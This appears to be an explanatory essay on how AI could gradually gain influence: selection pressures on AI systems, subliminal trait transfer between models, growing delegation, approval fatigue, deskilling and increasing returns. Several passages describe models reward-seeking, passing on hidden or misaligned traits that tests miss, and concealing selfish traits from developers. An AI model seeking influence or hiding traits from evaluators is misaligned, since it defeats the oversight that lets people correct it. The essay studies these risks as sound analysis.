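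More varied training may favour reward-seeking. The habit of working out what a grader will reward could carry over from programming to customer service, while skill at either task might not help much with the other. Each new kind of task would then strengthen the habit, but the model would still have to learn each task's ordinary skills separately. This is a theoretical possibility, and to predict whether it will happen in a real training run, researchers would need to measure how often reward-seeking appears at the start, how much it helps and how well it transfers. A reward-seeking model need not have influence as a goal, but its good behaviour depends on what it expects graders to reward.

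### Competition without a plan

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His argument, which does not require any system to plan, has two main premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of people. The system need not intend this. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish, and so does one that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems. This definition covers a good deal of ordinary automation, which makes the conclusion easier to establish but less alarming than it sounds.

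Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that competition has already eroded some safety properties. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The neural networks that replaced such programs can do far more, but nobody fully understands how they work. This history shows that developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance, but not that selfish systems beat unselfish ones.

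For this, the argument relies on its second premise, which Hendrycks supports mainly with hypothetical cases and comparisons with animals. A company might tell one agent never to break the law and another not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will generally do better. Similarly, a system closely tied to a firm's daily operations is more likely to still be running a year later than one that is easy to switch off.

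Animals cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that the reasons they do so would protect people from AI systems. Returning favours makes sense only while the other side has something to offer, and people may eventually have little that advanced AI systems need. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to people. Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but a group of only AI systems might outcompete one that included people.

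How much these considerations matter depends on the market. Customers may avoid an agent that exposes them to lawsuits, and a firm may insist on an assistant it can easily replace. Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect some selection for systems that are hard to remove, but the size of that advantage is an empirical question that can't be settled from his examples.

### What models inherit from other models

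Inheritance is easier to study in a laboratory. Copying a model's weights preserves all its traits, but companies also train new models on text that older ones have written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this text can pass on an older model's traits even when those traits don't appear in it. They called this *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says "cat", although it has never seen the instruction and its new training data doesn't mention cats.

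The effect also occurs in ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model was told to love a particular animal and then paraphrased text on other subjects. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The transfer occurred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

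For selection to work over many rounds, traits must survive more than one step. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a small open model to prefer owls, then passed the preference through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers its predecessor had produced. When asked to choose an animal, the owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

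Each generation kept about 86% of the previous generation's rate from the first to the fifth, and about 93% from the fifth to the tenth. If a trait in the shop example faded this quickly, an advantage of 5% per round would not stop the decline. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three teachers because unusually large shares of their output passed the filter, so other lineages might do worse.

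Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable channel. They link it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when this addition was moderate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede a user's question. One student model named wolves in 50% of answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them, compared with 9% for the original model.

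*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that its strength varied with the trait, the task and the model, and that one family of models did not show it. The original work found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish the training method it offers to outside users, so it's unclear whether the same limits apply to its models.

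A trait's persistence alone does not explain growing influence. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether seven traits, including sycophancy and contempt for humanity, grow stronger when models learn repeatedly from their predecessors' output. When each round retrained the original model to imitate the latest output, most traits held steady or faded. In tests where the models wrote free-form documents, traits grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth usually came with a loss of coherence. For example, one model trained to be superstitiously optimistic ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

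Imitation alone rarely strengthened traits, but traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept the weights from round to round and trained each version to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. A company would be doing something similar if it kept updating one model on users' choices and users consistently preferred the newer version's answers. The researchers assumed this preference and did not test whether real users have it.

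These studies measure inheritance, mostly of harmless traits such as a liking for owls. In the original work, models also passed on misaligned behaviour. None of these experiments tests whether influential systems leave more copies than less influential ones when the two compete.

### Breeding AI systems for obedience

The main objection to the comparison with natural selection is that people decide which AI systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Similarly, GPT-5 came from decisions made by people at OpenAI, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself.

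Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They add that engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rivals, which makes AI development less like evolution in the wild. They don't claim that breeding guarantees safety. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

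An imperfect safety test can be enough to cancel a small advantage. Suppose the assistant with the 5% advantage also fails a safety test 5% more often than its rival. If the developer discards every copy that fails, the advantage disappears, even though the test misses most copies with the unwanted trait. But suppose the trait has a crude form, which the test catches 10% of the time, and a subtle form, which it never catches. The crude form then dies out, while the subtle form spreads as if there were no test.

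Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which also suggests the best reply to their objection. Developers can see what a model writes, how it scores and how often people come back to it, but not directly why an answer earned a high rating or why a customer stayed. The sales figures look the same whether a shopkeeper renews a contract because the assistant is excellent or because switching would take a month.

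A system might also hide an unwanted trait. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Natural selection could explain it only if each generation became slightly more selfish without designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect this. Their reply is effective against a purely Darwinian account, but less so against Christiano, who thinks training might find an influence-seeking policy without any gradual build-up. It also doesn't cover a trait that goes unnoticed because nobody tests for it.

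The experiments on inheritance show how a test can miss a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but measurements of the networks' internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction on every question. The researchers could make these measurements because they had trained the teachers and knew what to look for, which a developer searching for an unknown trait would not. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up related traits, so testing only for the teacher's own trait may not be enough.

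Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases show that inspecting the training text is not a reliable safeguard, but developers have other options. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the transfer by changing the training method, while preserving much of what the student was supposed to learn. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to detect and block hidden traits without harming task performance. The traits developers can select against therefore depend partly on the quality of their tools, which are improving.

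Even a developer with excellent instruments controls only its own models. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between companies can produce results none of them intended, but they deny that a ruthless market amounts to blind selection, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. The aviation comparison helps only up to a point, because plane crashes are public and airlines lose customers over them, whereas a firm's growing dependence on its AI supplier may not look like a failure to anyone.

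### When people stop controlling the copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", and selection could favour self-preservation and dominance in them, as it does in wild animals. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers selection a better-founded worry than instrumental convergence because it is already known to produce selfish creatures.

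Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems that left human control might plan their own evolution, so selection would not necessarily become blind. People could also lose much of their control while still approving every release. If AI systems help to build their successors and run the safety tests, people choose from candidates that other AI systems have already narrowed down. Christiano warns that automated safeguards would also face the pressure towards influence-seeking, so a developer would have to check the testing systems as carefully as the systems they test.

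## Why do people hand over more decisions as a system improves?

People can keep approving an AI system's releases and actions while making fewer and fewer decisions themselves. *Delegation* means handing a decision, or the right to act without approval, to a system. It often grows because the system does good work, even if the system has no goal of gaining power and nobody selects systems for their influence.

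An insurance company that uses AI to assess claims might go through these steps:

1. Clerks check every recommendation. They find few mistakes, so they begin to check only a sample.
2. The sample looks good, so a manager lets the system settle claims under £1,000 without approval. A year later she raises the limit to £5,000.
3. The company doesn't replace clerks who leave. Those who stay rarely assess a claim from scratch, and new recruits never learn how.
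4. A fault comes to light, but too few people can still do the work. The company would have to hire and train a new team, so it puts up with the fault.

Each step can be reasonable for the person who takes it. The clerks have other work to do, the manager's customers get their money sooner, and the finance director saves on salaries. Whoever finds the fault compares its cost with the cost of a new team. The company ends up unable to settle claims without its supplier, although nobody decided that it should be.

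*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) models part of this sequence. In the model, an organisation assigns tasks to people or machines according to their quality for the price and how well they fit with the rest of its work. The fit improves with use, as other processes adapt to whatever already handles most of the tasks. An AI system that stays ahead for long enough therefore gets most of the work, even if it is far from perfect. Shu and Wei assume these responses and do not measure them. An obvious drop in the system's quality could also remove the advantage that drives the result.

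### When checking stops being worth the time

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk £2 to check each decision the system makes, a mistake costs the insurer £100, and the clerk catches 80% of mistakes. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each check saves £4 on average and is worth making. If the system improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, each check saves 80p on average, and the insurer does better without it. The break-even error rate is 2.5%.

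This calculation leaves out rare, expensive mistakes. If one claim in 10,000 contains an error that costs £100,000, checking for it saves another £8 per claim on average, four times the cost of the check. But a clerk who checks 5,000 claims a year has about a 61% chance of seeing no such error that year, so months of good results are weak evidence that it is safe to stop checking.

The calculation also depends on clerks staying alert. If a bored clerk catches only 10% of ordinary mistakes, checking for them isn't worthwhile unless the system is wrong more than 20% of the time. Careless checking looks like a waste of money, which gives the insurer a reason to stop it.

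*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily, sometimes against one's own judgment. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI in medical record-keeping, cites a study of software that advises on prescriptions. When the software gave wrong advice, clinicians abandoned a correct initial judgment in about 5% of cases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one of the agent's routine permission requests was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

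The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to justify a change to its product. Still, the lower rate in long sessions fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they check a plan for the whole task more closely than another individual command.

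An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default on several paid plans, instead of asking the user about each action. Judging by the company's figures, the change is sensible, and it shows how poor human checking can become a reason to consult people less.

### How permissions widen

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code varies with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

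Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one person changed. Data on interruptions also leaves out problems that users didn't notice.

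Better performance seems to justify some of the extra freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But in a sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude models classified these actions, and people may have reviewed some of them where Anthropic could not see it.

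A user can also grant more permission than she intends. If she tires of approving each test, she might give the agent standing permission to run Python programs. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, she has in effect approved almost anything. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing rule for such commands, and many of the rules were this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

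Old permissions can return without the user approving them again. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, found that a new session in Anthropic's Claude Cowork started without earlier permissions, but that reopening an old session restored the permissions the user had granted in it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes the most independent agents by the role left to the user. An *approver* decides what to do when the agent meets a failure or a risky action, while an *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. An organisation can drift from approving to observing without changing its rules. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy gives it. It suggests measuring how long approvers take, how often they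 edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch wrong proposals that testers plant.

### More work than people can review

People can also check a system less even when they trust it no more than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they become part of it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

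Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the output of colleagues whose use had not changed. In their main estimate, AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are of the exact amount, because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

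The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show that the amount of human reviewing increased. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that received a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that received no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

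When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. So trust doesn't seem to have led reviewers to approve AI code with less scrutiny. They had more code than they could read, and the company sent the rest to automated reviewers.

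The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A manager with these figures would have had little reason to restore human review. However, the figures can miss security holes, serious incidents and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets, so its experience is probably not typical.

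The pattern is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use received a human review, and this rate hardly changed over time. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, to below 30%. Their rate was already low at the start, so habit explains part of the difference.

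*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted requests from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the reverse was true for work done without AI. The less responsible group may have used AI mainly for small, safe changes, but they are also least able to catch an agent's mistakes themselves.

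### Do people lose the skill?

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes *deskilling*, losing an ability one already has, from *never-skilling*, failing to acquire an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. An organisation can lose a skill either way, but it may notice never-skilling only when its older staff retire.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software was introduced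 with those from the three months after.

The 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive on days without the software, which would still be bad for patients but easier to fix.

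A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
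|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate appeared higher after its removal than before, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination, so there was no clear sign that they had lost skill or learned from the software. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after removal than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma is outside that interval, but its own interval, a fall of 11% to 47%, overlaps with it. The settings also differed, because the Norwegian doctors gave up the software altogether, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others, which may have made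 it easier for them to relax.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though it covered only six doctors. A critical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling and found it only in the Polish study. Deskilling in medicine is therefore possible but poorly established. All these doctors also kept performing colonoscopies themselves, so we can learn little from the studies about people who stop doing a task altogether.

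### What it costs to take a decision back

Taking work back from an AI system costs much more if the people who used to do it have left. To use invented figures, suppose the insurer's claims team had ten clerks, each paid £50,000 a year. If they are still on the payroll, they need two weeks of refresher training to take the work back. If they have left, the insurer must spend £10,000 to recruit each replacement and pay the new clerks for six months before they can work alone. The AI system handles the claims in the meantime.

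| | Team still employed | Team gone |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | £0 | £100,000 |
| Pay during training | about £20,000 | £250,000 |
| Total cost of reversal | about £20,000 | £350,000 |
| Extra yearly cost worth tolerating | £10,000 | £175,000 |

The last row assumes that the insurer takes work back only if two years of savings would cover the expense of doing so. While it still has the team, the insurer would drop the system once mistakes or price rises made the system £10,000 a year more expensive than the clerks. After the team has gone, the insurer would keep the system until that difference reached £175,000 a year. The supplier could then raise its price by much more without losing the customer, even though its product is no better. In Emerson's terms, the insurer has become more dependent on the supplier because the alternative has become more expensive.

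The insurer could keep a few clerks in practice. But it would have to pay their salaries this year and would benefit only if something went wrong, perhaps under a different manager. If its competitors have also dismissed their clerks, experienced replacements may be hard to find at any salary, which is one reason writers on gradual disempowerment worry about whole economies. There is less evidence for this last step than for the earlier ones, since none of the studies above follows an organisation that dismissed its experts and later tried to replace them.

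### People also take decisions back

One objection is that people notice failures and respond to them. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and corrected its work after about 46% of prompts. The rates were similar even when users relied on the agent to write all the code. Experts don't always defer to a capable system either. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that doctors who could consult ChatGPT diagnosed cases no better than doctors who couldn't. ChatGPT alone did better than both groups, so the doctors who consulted it would have matched it if they had simply adopted its answers.

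Organisations sometimes withdraw a system altogether. Zhou's hospital unit in California tried colonoscopy software for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it. The difference was too small to be meaningful, and the unit stopped using the software. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

These cases show that delegation doesn't grow automatically. However, people can correct an agent's work without taking the work back, and a programmer may correct an agent all day while giving it more to do. The two organisations that withdrew a system could also do so easily, because the hospital's doctors still performed colonoscopies without the software and OpenAI still had the earlier version of its model.

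The hospital also had unassisted examinations to compare with the assisted ones. An insurer whose clerks have all left has no human decisions to compare with its system's, so it may discover that the system has started to reject valid claims only after enough customers complain.

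## Does a lead in AI make further gains easier?

An insurer that can no longer settle claims without its AI supplier gives that supplier a dependable income. If the supplier spends the income on a better system, it may attract more insurers, and the next improvement will be easier to pay for. Economists call this *increasing returns*, a situation in which each gain makes the next one cheaper or larger. Arguments that AI will concentrate power usually rely on at least one of three such loops:

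- People use a product, the company learns from how they use it, and the improved product attracts more people.
- A more capable system earns more money, which buys the computing power to train a still more capable one.
- AI systems help to design and program their successors, so the next improvements arrive sooner.

Even if a lead in AI makes further gains easier, that lead can still shrink each year. Whether it does depends on how much each gain helps produce the next.

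### A model of the gap

Suppose a company's capability is C = R^β, where R is its resources (data, computing power or research effort), and its resources in the next round are C^α. The exponent β measures how strongly capability responds to resources. With β = 0.5, for example, a company with four times the resources has twice the capability. The exponent α measures how strongly capability brings in new resources.

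If one company has G times the resources of another, it will have G^(αβ) times as much in the next round. Each round therefore multiplies the logarithm of this ratio by αβ. A 2:1 lead changes as follows.

| αβ | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 2.71 | 3.31 | 73 |

When αβ is 0.5, the leader's advantage still helps it in every round, but by less each time. If cheaper chips also triple everyone's resources in each round, both companies accumulate power very quickly. The tripling doesn't change the ratio between them in any round, so their shares still become more equal.

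The model assumes that neither company gains from the other's work, but a follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff or train on its system's answers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) mentions that AI laboratories already try to train on the output of leading models. If copying removes a quarter of the logarithm of the gap in each round, an αβ of 1.2, which would otherwise widen the lead, becomes 0.9, and a 2:1 lead shrinks to about 1.7:1 after three rounds.

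### What a company learns from its users

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways of learning from customers. *Across-user learning* improves a product for everyone, as when data from some drivers improve the traffic predictions in Google Maps for all drivers. *Within-user learning* improves it only for the person who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns how warm one household likes to be.

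Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that learn from their customers and set new prices in every period. In the simplest version, with only across-user learning, a firm that wins the customers in one period has a bigger advantage in the next, so it wins every later period too. But the firm that wins first need not be the one that starts with more data.

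Suppose two translation apps cost the same to run. The older app has learned all it can from its users' corrections, which makes it worth £4 a month more to each user than an app that has learned nothing. The newer app has learned nothing yet, but its algorithm is better, so a month of similar corrections would make it worth £6 a month more. The older company can cut its price to cost, so the newer one has to charge £4 below cost for the first month to attract users. After that, it can charge £2 above cost every month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, those later profits are worth £18 per user today, well above the £4 loss, and the plan is profitable at any discount factor above 2/3. The older company's data therefore protect it only from rivals that cannot learn more than it did or cannot afford to wait for later profits.

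Within-user learning makes people reluctant to leave, since they would have to start again with a product that doesn't know them, but it doesn't help a company win new customers. A product that also learns across users is harder to displace. People prefer the product they expect others to choose, because once they have settled in, they will keep benefiting from what it learns from those other users. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably has this advantage, although switching to Bing is free. A chatbot that remembers its users and also trains on their conversations would have it too.

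Even so, customer data often give only a modest lead. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give several reasons:

- The data may have little to do with why people buy the product. A smart television can record everything its owner watches, but she probably chose it for the picture.
- Learning can run out early. A thermostat soon knows a household's habits, which helps to explain why Nest, the first company to sell smart ones, now has serious competitors.
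- Rivals can copy improvements they can see, or get similar data elsewhere. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each user's voice, but researchers then trained systems on existing recordings that work for almost anyone, and many companies now sell them.
- A large collection may contain the wrong data. The founder of x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email, said that Google had no useful data for the task despite running Gmail and Google Calendar, since none of its records showed how people respond to an AI agent's proposals.

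Rare cases are the main exception to the diminishing returns from more data. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy after a moderate number of test miles but need far more to reach 99.99%. People can't trust the system with their lives without that extra accuracy, so more data can remain valuable long after improvement has slowed. The same may be true of AI agents that handle money or medical records.

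Researchers disagree about how much this loop matters for generative AI. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that access to data does not currently keep new companies out, because developers can buy training data or use open collections. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power depends increasingly on control over how new data is generated, and less on the size of existing collections. Her main case is Google's illegal monopoly in search. Both could be right, since a new company can buy a great deal of text but usually can't buy records of how people use a rival's product. Hagiu and Wright cite evidence that search results improve with more data on earlier searches, especially personal data. None of these works measures whether the newest chatbot models gain much from having more users.

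### How chance can lock in a winner

A lead can also last because each customer's choice makes the next customer more likely to choose the same technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that small accidents early on can lead a market to settle permanently on one technology. Arthur had set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

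In the model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because experience makes it more reliable. Suppose a natural preference is worth 3 points to a customer and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to it. At first everyone follows their natural preference, and the lead drifts back and forth at random. But once A is ahead by 4, even the people who prefer B choose A, and A's lead can only grow. On average, one technology locks in after 16 customers.

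At the moment A locks in, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would win back the people who prefer B. A hundred customers later, the subsidy would have to exceed 101 points. The winner may not be the better technology in the long run. B might have improved much faster if people had adopted it, but they stop choosing it before anyone can find out.

Some of Arthur's assumptions fit AI less well. In his model, each customer chooses once and never switches, and nobody owns either technology, so no company can cut its price to win customers back. The benefit of popularity also grows without limit. If popularity could add at most 2 points in the example, nobody would abandon a preference worth 3, and the two technologies would split the market about evenly.

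That last change describes a product whose learning runs out well. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that the network effects created by data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to lock customers in. Businesses that can change their AI supplier every year also differ from Arthur's customers. Businesses that have dismissed the staff who could do the work are more like Arthur's customers, but a rival AI company could still win them over if it could take on the work without much disruption.

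### Revenue and computing power

The second loop fits the gap model directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops with *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. For this loop, α is the elasticity of a company's revenue with respect to the capability of its systems, and β is the elasticity of capability with respect to the computing power and data that the revenue buys. If αβ exceeds 1, the loop can keep accelerating by itself.

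Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has risen about threefold a year, with outliers such as Anthropic. The total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. These figures show that a great deal of money is going into computing power, but not that the leader is getting a growing share of it.

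The loop runs through investors as well as customers. Outside investors finance most of what the laboratories spend, so budgets depend on what investors expect as well as what a system earns today. This could strengthen a lead if investors favour whichever company is ahead, or weaken it if they see more to gain from a promising company in third place. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how a laboratory's financing responds to its models' capabilities, but there are no credible estimates yet.

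A larger company can also spread the cost of developing a model over more customers. If two companies each spend £1 billion on a model, one with 100 million customers needs £10 from each to cover the cost, while one with 10 million needs £100. This makes it hard for a small company to enter the market, but it gives a giant little advantage over other giants that can also afford the cost. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how the technology that makes computing power, data and talent so important has also produced fierce competition among the leading companies.

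A follower may not need to spend as much as the leader did. In 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. A follower that knows which experiments worked can presumably skip many of those that failed.

Building more computing power also depends on local communities and customers, which a leading company does not control. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in the past three years. Such opposition slows the whole industry, though it may help companies that have already built their data centres. Customers also have to keep finding AI systems worth paying for. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine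 in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though on average executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Many AI researchers worry most about a feedback loop that doesn't depend on customers. If an AI system can do AI research, its developer can use it to build a better one, which can do better research. Writers call this *recursive self-improvement*, but they use the term for anything from a programming tool that helps its own developers to a fully automated laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when AI progress would enter a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

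Fully automating AI research would not guarantee that further gains become easier. Improvements usually become harder to find as a field advances. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research. An automated laboratory could therefore get better at research every year and still make slower progress, if the remaining problems got harder faster than it improved. This possibility is a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

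Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by *algorithmic efficiency*. A method is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the computing power. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 by 2026. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

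They estimate two of the three from past trends and then work out how large the other would have to be.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first elasticity is about 1. Research effort here combines human researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research.
2. Capability is measurable on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score.
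3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort in turn. That takes an increase of about 15% for each point.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

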